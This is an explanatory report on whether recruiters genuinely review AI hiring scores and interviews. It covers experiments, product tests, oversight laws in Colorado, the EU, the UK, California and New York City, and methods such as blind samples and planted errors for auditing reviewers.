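Kaya and Bogers also found that recruiters contacted women at a lower rate than men in about 85% of 87 job categories, so occupational differences do not explain all of the imbalance. But they did not compare the three methods within categories, which would have better tested whether the combination helps.

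Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender in its search results, so recruiters had less opportunity to favour or avoid women deliberately than the Swedish managers, who received a list of names. This may partly explain why human selection had such different effects, although the Swedish managers treated women proportionately anyway.

Jobindex does not know whom employers eventually hired, but it has data on how candidates replied to recruiters' messages. More balanced selections received very slightly more positive replies. At least by this limited measure, the fairer selections were no less suitable.

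### When AI interviews and people decide

AI can also change the evidence recruiters review without recommending anyone. In Jabarian and Henkel's randomised experiment with AI and human interviewers, recruiters were filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They decided whether to make an offer after reviewing the interview's recording and transcript and the applicant's standardised test results. Because of the random assignment, the experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than the Swedish and Danish records.

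Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of applicants assigned to the AI interviewer and 8.70% of those assigned to a human interviewer. This 12% increase amounts to about one more offer per 100 applicants. Only 15% of the recruiters who gave forecasts predicted an increase.

The additional offers do not seem to have gone to worse candidates. Among applicants who accepted an offer, 60% of those interviewed by AI were still in the job a month after starting, compared with 57% of those interviewed by a person. In the 2026 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel also found no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

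One likely reason is that recruiters received better information. The median AI interview covered nine topics, compared with five for the median human interview. But recruiters gave AI interviews less weight than human ones. For applicants who came to a recruitment site in person, an interview score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by about 10 percentage points when the recruiter conducted the interview and about 7 points when the AI did. Recruiters seemed to give more weight to the language test instead, though this shift was less certain.

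Distrust of AI could explain the lower weight, but so could recruiters not having been in the interview. Recruiters in the human-interviewer condition assessed only interviews they had conducted themselves. They might discount a colleague's interview just as much, but the experiment did not test this.

Recruiters may also take longer to review interviews they didn't conduct. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters needed about twice as long to review AI interviews. Some of that time may be waiting, because the researchers found that using AI moved the queue from the scheduling stage to the evaluation stage.

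Offer rates varied widely between recruiters, even after standardised AI interviews. Recruiters who made many offers after their own interviews also tended to make many after AI interviews. Differences in local applicants and vacancies may explain some of the variation.

Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm after the study ended. The firm had supplied the data but had no role in the analysis, and the researchers had registered the experiment in advance.

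### How two products made scores hard to check

To check a score, a recruiter needs to know what it is based on and how much it would change if the software assessed the same person again. The campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms that give applicants match scores, Manatal and Talenteria, and reported the results in *Humanless Resources?* (July 2026). According to the group's *Technical Annex* (2026), staff used free trials to create ten identical vacancies for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. One staff member then applied to all ten legal vacancies with the same CV, and another did the same for the technologist vacancies.

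**Inconsistent scores.** Talenteria scored the legal officer's CV from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, and the technologist's CV from 1.9 to 3.3. Manatal was more consistent and gave eight of the ten technologist applications a score of 28%, but it scored one CV written by ChatGPT at both 55% and 78%. Talenteria's AI interviewer also scored the same scripted answers from 4.9 to 6.0.

A recruiter normally sees only one score per applicant, so they can't see this variation. If one applicant has 7.2 and another has 5.5, the recruiter may look for a difference between them that doesn't exist. The problem is worst near a cut-off. Two of the ten legal officer applications scored below 6, which the testers later set as the cut-off for automatic rejection. With that cut-off, the software would be expected to reject the same person about one time in five.

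In the later round, Talenteria rejected two technologist applications that scored 2.83 but not others with the same score. A recruiter could not have relied on the rejection folder to review everyone below the cut-off.

Consistency alone would not make scores trustworthy. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4 million applications screened by one vendor's algorithms. The algorithms always give the same result for the same input, so the researchers could work out what would have happened if applicants had applied for every position. Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would predict. A recruiter at one employer would see only one of those recommendations, and so would have no reason to suspect a pattern.

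**Unexplained scores.** Both platforms produced a short summary of how each applicant matched the job but did not explain how they calculated the score. Talenteria gave one applicant 7 out of 10. Its summary listed less than three years' relevant experience, when a higher score required seven years, and a lack of depth in human rights work. A recruiter could check the years of experience against the CV but could not tell how many points the shortfall should take off.

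When the testers added a requirement for one of the United Nations' official languages, Manatal raised a candidate's score from 60% to 70%, although the CV listed no language qualifications. A recruiter could find this kind of error only by changing the criteria and comparing scores.

Both platforms also gave higher scores to CVs that ChatGPT had written using the job advertisement, even though these still had placeholders in square brackets instead of a degree. Recruiters would notice this if they opened the CV, but not from the scores alone. Talenteria (2026) replied that it does not deliberately favour AI-written CVs, and that a CV tailored to the advertisement contains more matching terms.

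Recruiters saw the algorithm's assessment by default, so they probably knew an applicant's score before forming their own opinion. At the time of the tests, they could override the recommendation by moving a low-scoring applicant into the accepted folder, but they could not change the score. Privacy International points out that a colleague who later took over the vacancy might think the applicant was in that folder by mistake.

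Talenteria says recruiters can now replace the match score with their own. It has also moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 models to the GPT-5 family, and now scores applicants against more specific requirements. Manatal did not respond. With Talenteria's override, a wrong score no longer has to stay in an applicant's file, but recruiters still see the algorithm's score first. Talenteria releases a new version about once a month, so what recruiters learn about the software's weaknesses may soon be out of date.

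Talenteria acknowledged that scores may vary somewhat, and said qualified people may also weigh the same CV differently. The reply is fair because Privacy International did not test how consistently recruiters would have scored the same CVs. Its tests used two people's work histories and trial accounts of two products, so they show that such inconsistencies occurred but not how common they are.

### What records reveal about a recruiter's reasons

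Hiring records, like override logs, rarely include the reason for a decision. Hoffman and colleagues could therefore assess recruiters' exceptions as a whole, but could not tell whether any particular exception was justified.

Better records would rule out some explanations. If employers recorded job offers as well as hires, researchers could identify the green applicants who turned a job down. Employers could also ask recruiters to write down their reasons, though a recruiter who acted on prejudice might give a more acceptable reason.

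Product tests reveal even less about how recruiters reason, because no working recruiter takes part. They can show that a product gives recruiters no way to correct a score, but not whether recruiters believe the scores or read the CVs.

Researchers can learn more by combining records with recruiters' own accounts. Jabarian and Henkel asked recruiters how important interviews were compared with tests, then examined their decisions. Only those who said interviews mattered more gave clearly less weight to interviews that the AI had conducted. This makes it more likely that recruiters treated AI interviews differently, but it does not show whether they distrusted the AI or preferred to rely on conversations they had conducted themselves.

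## How the law separates real review from a formality

Employers' records rarely show why a recruiter followed or rejected an AI's recommendation. In Colorado, an employer without that evidence may soon have to give rejected applicants an explanation and a second review. Other jurisdictions also try to distinguish reviewers who make the decision themselves from those who only sign off on it, but they approach this differently.

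The EU, the UK and California have rules on automated decisions that apply only when no person had a meaningful part in the decision, so they don't apply when a recruiter does a genuine review. Colorado's law applies when software materially influenced the decision, even if a person made it. The EU's separate AI Act applies because of the tool's purpose, regardless of what the recruiter does.

### Colorado presumes that the score mattered

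Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers automated technology that "materially influences" an important decision about a person, such as whether to hire them. An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people.

An employer that uses such a tool must tell applicants about it beforehand. Within 30 days of a rejection, it must explain the decision and the tool's part in it. The applicant can then ask how to correct wrong personal data, and can request a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

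It is hard to know whether a score influenced a decision, and recruiters themselves often misjudge this. The state's attorney general therefore adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that put the burden of proof on the employer. Staney (2026) quotes the main provisions in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters. If software produces a score, ranking, classification or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, the law presumes that it materially influenced the decision.

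This presumption will probably apply to most employers with screening software. The August draft used a similar description. *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips, says that the draft's description fitted most screening tools in applicant tracking systems.

The employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information besides the output, and had the authority, the subject knowledge and the time reasonably necessary to do so. A decision that went against the output also counts in the employer's favour. None of this evidence concerns the reviewer's motive, so an employer that allows recruiters enough time but rewards only speed could still produce it.

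In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. If the manager picks the highest-ranked candidate without considering other evidence, the employer has no rebuttal. Staney quotes Fisher Phillips: "Saying 'a human made the final call' is not, by itself, a rebuttal."

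### How much influence Colorado allows

In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two versions of the test. Under the first, a factor was minor enough to ignore only if its effect was trifling. An employer could rebut the presumption by showing, for instance, that the reviewer had recorded a judgment before the output was available. Under the second, the output could matter somewhat, as long as independent information played a significantly larger role.

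The October draft adopted the second version, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a submission from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The evidence Staney lists from the adopted rules follows the same approach.

This choice makes rebuttal easier than the psychological evidence justifies. In the French experiment by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, recruiters had both résumés in front of them, and an algorithm's wrong advice still changed the choice of about one in five. Any of those recruiters could truthfully say that they had reviewed substantial other information. Evidence of such a review shows that a recruiter was able to decide independently, but it doesn't show that they did.

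Crenshaw has the opposite complaint. The October draft presumed that the output had influenced any decision consistent with it, even when a trained reviewer had reached the same conclusion independently. He argues that this confuses correlation with causation and discourages employers from reviewing at all.

A recruiter's agreement with an AI recommendation does not prove that the recommendation influenced the decision. But a presumption of influence only settles who must produce the evidence. The employer can record what the recruiter read at the time, whereas a rejected applicant has no way of finding out. The presumption does burden careful employers, who must document good reviews as well as conduct them.

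An employer that rebuts the presumption is exempt from the law's duties for that decision, so the applicant gets neither the explanation nor the right to a second review. The employer is also the first to judge whether its own evidence is good enough. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and employers have 60 days to correct a violation. In early December 2026, the final formalities for the rules were still pending, and a court had suspended enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

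### The second review in Colorado

Applicants who ask for a human review are entitled to a stricter one. The statute requires a trained reviewer who has authority to change the decision, considers the relevant primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the tool's purpose and limitations and the main factors behind its output. Under the adopted rules, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI "may not assist".

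This review could help applicants whose applications no recruiter read. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) describes an employer whose software picks 10 of 87 applicants to interview. The employer must give information to all 77 others. Under the same draft, an employer fails to comply if it cannot accurately explain the main reasons for the outcome, which would be difficult if the vendor does not explain its match score.

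The statute still leaves two gaps. Applicants can correct wrong facts about themselves, but they have no right to correct a score, even an unstable one. The statute also excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise or draft information for human review, so an AI summary that leaves out a candidate's best answer could affect the decision without triggering any duty.

### When a real review takes a decision outside the law

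Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Employers may still automate such decisions if a law authorises it, if it is necessary for a contract or if the person explicitly consents. In the last two cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

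Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, an employer cannot avoid Article 22's limits on "solely" automated decisions by adding a signature or otherwise fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023, after drivers challenged Uber's decisions to deactivate their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the company had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

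In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), also from 2023, the EU's Court of Justice asked at what point an automated decision takes place. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank decided. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would be answerable under Article 22, because only the bank would be making a decision, and that decision would not count as automated.

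A vendor that scores job applicants for employers is in much the same position as SCHUFA. If employers draw strongly on its scores, the scoring may itself be the automated decision, even if a recruiter signs off later. However, the court did not set a percentage of agreement at which reliance becomes strong. It was working from a national court's finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, and it did not have to decide how to treat a reviewer who read the file and independently agreed with the score.

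UK law still distinguishes real review from a formality, but the distinction now has different consequences. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. UK employers can now automate most significant decisions without one of the GDPR's three justifications, although stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. They must tell applicants about these decisions, let them comment on and contest them, and provide human intervention on request. An employer whose review is a formality therefore breaks the law mainly by failing to provide these safeguards, as it probably will if it wrongly believes that its recruiters make the decisions.

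California's new rules also start on 1 January 2027. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), an opinion article for an association of privacy professionals, they cover only technology that substantially replaces human decision-making. A tool is exempt if its reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. These conditions resemble Colorado's, except that Colorado's list also includes time.

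### The EU AI Act and New York's audit law

The EU AI Act classifies software for filtering applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk. It has a narrow exception for tools that do not materially influence decisions, but the exception never covers tools that profile people, as most scoring tools do. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for hiring systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

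Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly. Under Article 26, employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

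A recruiter's careful review does not exempt the employer from these obligations, because the Act requires that review. The weak point is the emphasis on awareness, since knowing about a bias does not make a person immune to it. Wilson's experiments found no clear evidence that bias training made people less likely to follow biased recommendations. Article 14 also sets no minimum time per case and no standard for the share of errors a reviewer should catch.

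New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, instead requires an independent bias audit each year, a public summary of the results and advance notice to candidates. The audit compares how the tool selects or scores people of different sexes and ethnic groups, so it tests the software but not the recruiter's review.

New York City's Local Law 144 applies only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. The city's rules define this as relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer can therefore avoid the required bias audit by giving the score no more weight than other factors, or by claiming to. Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* and found published audits for only 18. Some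 of the others may not have used such tools, but the researchers could not tell because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

### One recruiter and 240 applications

Suppose an employer's software scores 240 applications and suggests whether to advance or reject each one. A recruiter has two hours to review them, or 30 seconds each. Company policy says she makes the decisions, and she can open every résumé and override any suggestion without asking permission. She overrides two or three suggestions, about 1%.

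| Law | What triggers the duties | Whether her sign-off avoids them | Likely result here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | A score that materially influences the decision, which the law presumes if the employer reviewed it | Only with evidence of an independent review | Covered, unless the employer can defend the 30 seconds |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision based solely on automated processing | Only if she has real influence, and perhaps not if the vendor's score is already the decision | Uncertain |
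| UK | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Only if her involvement is meaningful | Uncertain, but the employer may automate with safeguards |
| California | Technology that substantially replaces human decision-making | Yes, if she understands the score, analyses other information and can change the result | Depends on what she read |
| EU AI Act | The tool's intended use in recruitment | No | Covered from December 2027 |
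| New York City | A score that outweighs every other criterion or overrules other conclusions | Yes, if other criteria count at least as much | Depends on the weight she gives the score |

Her authority is clear, so most of these results depend on how she reviewed the applications, and the average of 30 seconds each is a poor guide to that. If the job requires a nursing licence and 200 applicants don't have one, she can reject each of them in five seconds. That leaves more than two and a half minutes for each of the other 40. If she instead spent 30 seconds on every applicant, she may have had time to read little more than the score and the latest job title.

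Thirty seconds is not unusually short compared with the experiments, since Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent about 20 seconds per application when they had no AI. But they had to judge only mathematical ability, and they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. An employer that cited their speed to defend its own review would also have to explain their errors.

In Colorado, the employer would need to show what the recruiter considered for the applicant who complained. Her two or three overrides would not help much, because overriding the score for one applicant is weak evidence of how she treated another. A log of which files she opened, and for how long, would be much more useful, though still incomplete, since a résumé can stay open while she does something else.

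### Why a 1% override rate proves nothing

If a recruiter overrides two or three of the software's 240 suggestions, the employer's log is the same whether the software is right about 99% of applicants or 85%. At 99%, the software makes two or three mistakes, and the recruiter may have corrected them all. At 85%, it makes 36, and at least 33 remain uncorrected.

Demanding more overrides would not help, because a recruiter with accurate software could meet the quota only by reversing correct suggestions.

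To interpret the override rate, the employer also needs to know whether the recruiter would have made the same decisions without the score and whether she notices when the score is wrong.

### Hiding the score on a random sample

An employer can answer the first question with a blind sample. The software scores all 240 applications as usual but hides the scores on 120 chosen at random. The recruiter decides on all 240, and the employer compares her decisions with the software's suggestions.

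Suppose she agrees with 119 of the 120 suggestions she can see (99%) and 96 of the 120 she can't (80%). Because the applications were assigned to the two groups at random, seeing the score probably accounts for most of the 19-point gap, give or take about seven points. Her review is then much less independent than the policy claims. If she had agreed with 118 of the hidden suggestions, her low override rate would be good evidence that she and the software simply reach the same conclusions.

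The comparison measures influence without requiring anyone to know the right answers, but it cannot show whether the influence was harmful. The experiments suggest that it often isn't. For example, the HR employees whom Cecil and colleagues tested would have done better if they had accepted all the advice. A recruiter who decides more independently may therefore satisfy the law better but choose worse candidates.

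To judge quality, the employer could ask two experienced recruiters to assess a smaller sample without seeing the software's scores. At ten minutes per application, forty applications would take each recruiter almost seven hours. Using two recruiters lets the employer measure how often people disagree with each other. If they differ on 12% of applications, a 15% disagreement with the software is weak evidence that the software is bad.

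### Planting errors

An employer can test whether a recruiter notices mistakes by planting some. For example, it could add an invented application from someone who plainly meets every requirement and give it a very low score. The recruiter should catch the error. The employer must be able to remove the invented applicants afterwards, so that they never take an interview from a real applicant.

If a recruiter catches two of ten planted errors, her detection rate is 20%, but with so few cases the true rate could be from 3% to 56%. Catching ten of 50 would narrow that range to 10% to 34%. Employers would therefore need to collect results over several months or across a team.

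Airports already do something similar. Their X-ray software inserts false images of weapons into pictures of passengers' bags and tells the screener afterwards. Laboratory research helps explain why this might work. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, a 2007 follow-up by Wolfe and colleagues, found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people stay alert when targets became rare again.

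Hiring software's mistakes may also be rare, and recruiters seldom get feedback on wrongful rejections. Planted errors would give recruiters more practice at catching mistakes and some feedback. If the software is right 99% of the time, adding ten planted errors to the 240 applications would raise the share of errors recruiters see from 1% to about 5%.

The comparison with airports is limited because a gun in a bag is a clear target, whereas people can disagree about whether an applicant is suitable. Planted errors have to be so obvious that everyone accepts them as errors, so they test only whether a recruiter is paying attention. A recruiter could catch every planted error and still miss a good applicant with an unusual career.

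### Recording a judgment before the score appears

The recruiter could also enter her own decision first, see the score, and then confirm or change her decision. The employer would learn how often the score changed her decisions and in which direction. Colorado's Department of Law listed such a record as evidence in the first of its August proposals, and the record would still be a good way to show independent review under the adopted rules.

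Fogliato, Chappidi, Lungren and colleagues (2022) tested this order in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists who examined X-rays using an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional opinion before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also found the advice less useful, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They took no longer over the task, which counters the common objection that this order is slower.

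The experiment provides good evidence that recording a judgment makes people more independent, but none that it makes them more accurate. Committing to an opinion may also make people defend it. For example, a recruiter who notes "reject" after a quick look might then dismiss a high score that should have made her look again.

None of this evidence on planted errors or recorded judgments comes from recruiters filling real vacancies. An employer could collect such evidence fairly cheaply by varying the order at random and following up the people it hires. Of the three checks, the blind sample depends least on findings from other fields, because it measures the score's effect on the employer's own recruiters.

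### Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies public policy and algorithms, argues that laws like these can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted solely automated decisions, some required that people be free to override the software, and some required "meaningful" human input.

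His first objection is that people cannot do what these policies require. Research shows that people follow bad advice, reject good advice and do not reliably correct bias. His second is that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes a flawed system look safe. Governments can then adopt software they would otherwise have to reject, and the blame for its mistakes shifts from the vendor and the agency to the employee who signed off on them.

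Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show with evidence that any oversight it proposes will work. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan.

He wrote about governments, but his argument applies to hiring with little change. A vendor can tell employers that its tool only supports decisions, and an employer can tell applicants that a person decided. The recruiter with 240 applications is then held responsible for choices she had 30 seconds to make. Public approval is harder to apply to hiring, because private employers do not normally ask the public which software they may buy.

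The best reply to Green comes from Johann Laux (2023), who accepts most of Green's evidence but disputes Green's conclusion. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of AI*, Laux agrees that overseers are unreliable and proposes that institutions plan for this as democracies plan for unreliable officials. His principles include requiring overseers to justify their decisions, limiting their terms, having several people decide together and letting others challenge the result. On this view, an employer should distrust and check its reviewers as well as its software.

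Laux also separates oversight that is part of the original decision from oversight that corrects a decision afterwards. This matters to applicants because a recruiter's first review may be hurried, and an appeal to a second person with the full file gives them a chance to point out that the software misread a job title. Even a tool that passed Green's test would make some mistakes like this, and an audit of its average accuracy would not correct them for the applicants affected.

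Green and Laux disagree less than their titles suggest, since Green would permit oversight if there is evidence that it works. Their arguments are strongest against rules that accept a reviewer's mere presence as oversight. Colorado's presumption partly answers them, because an employer must prove that the review took place. But the employer does not have to prove that the review caught any mistakes. Planted errors or a blind sample would provide that evidence.
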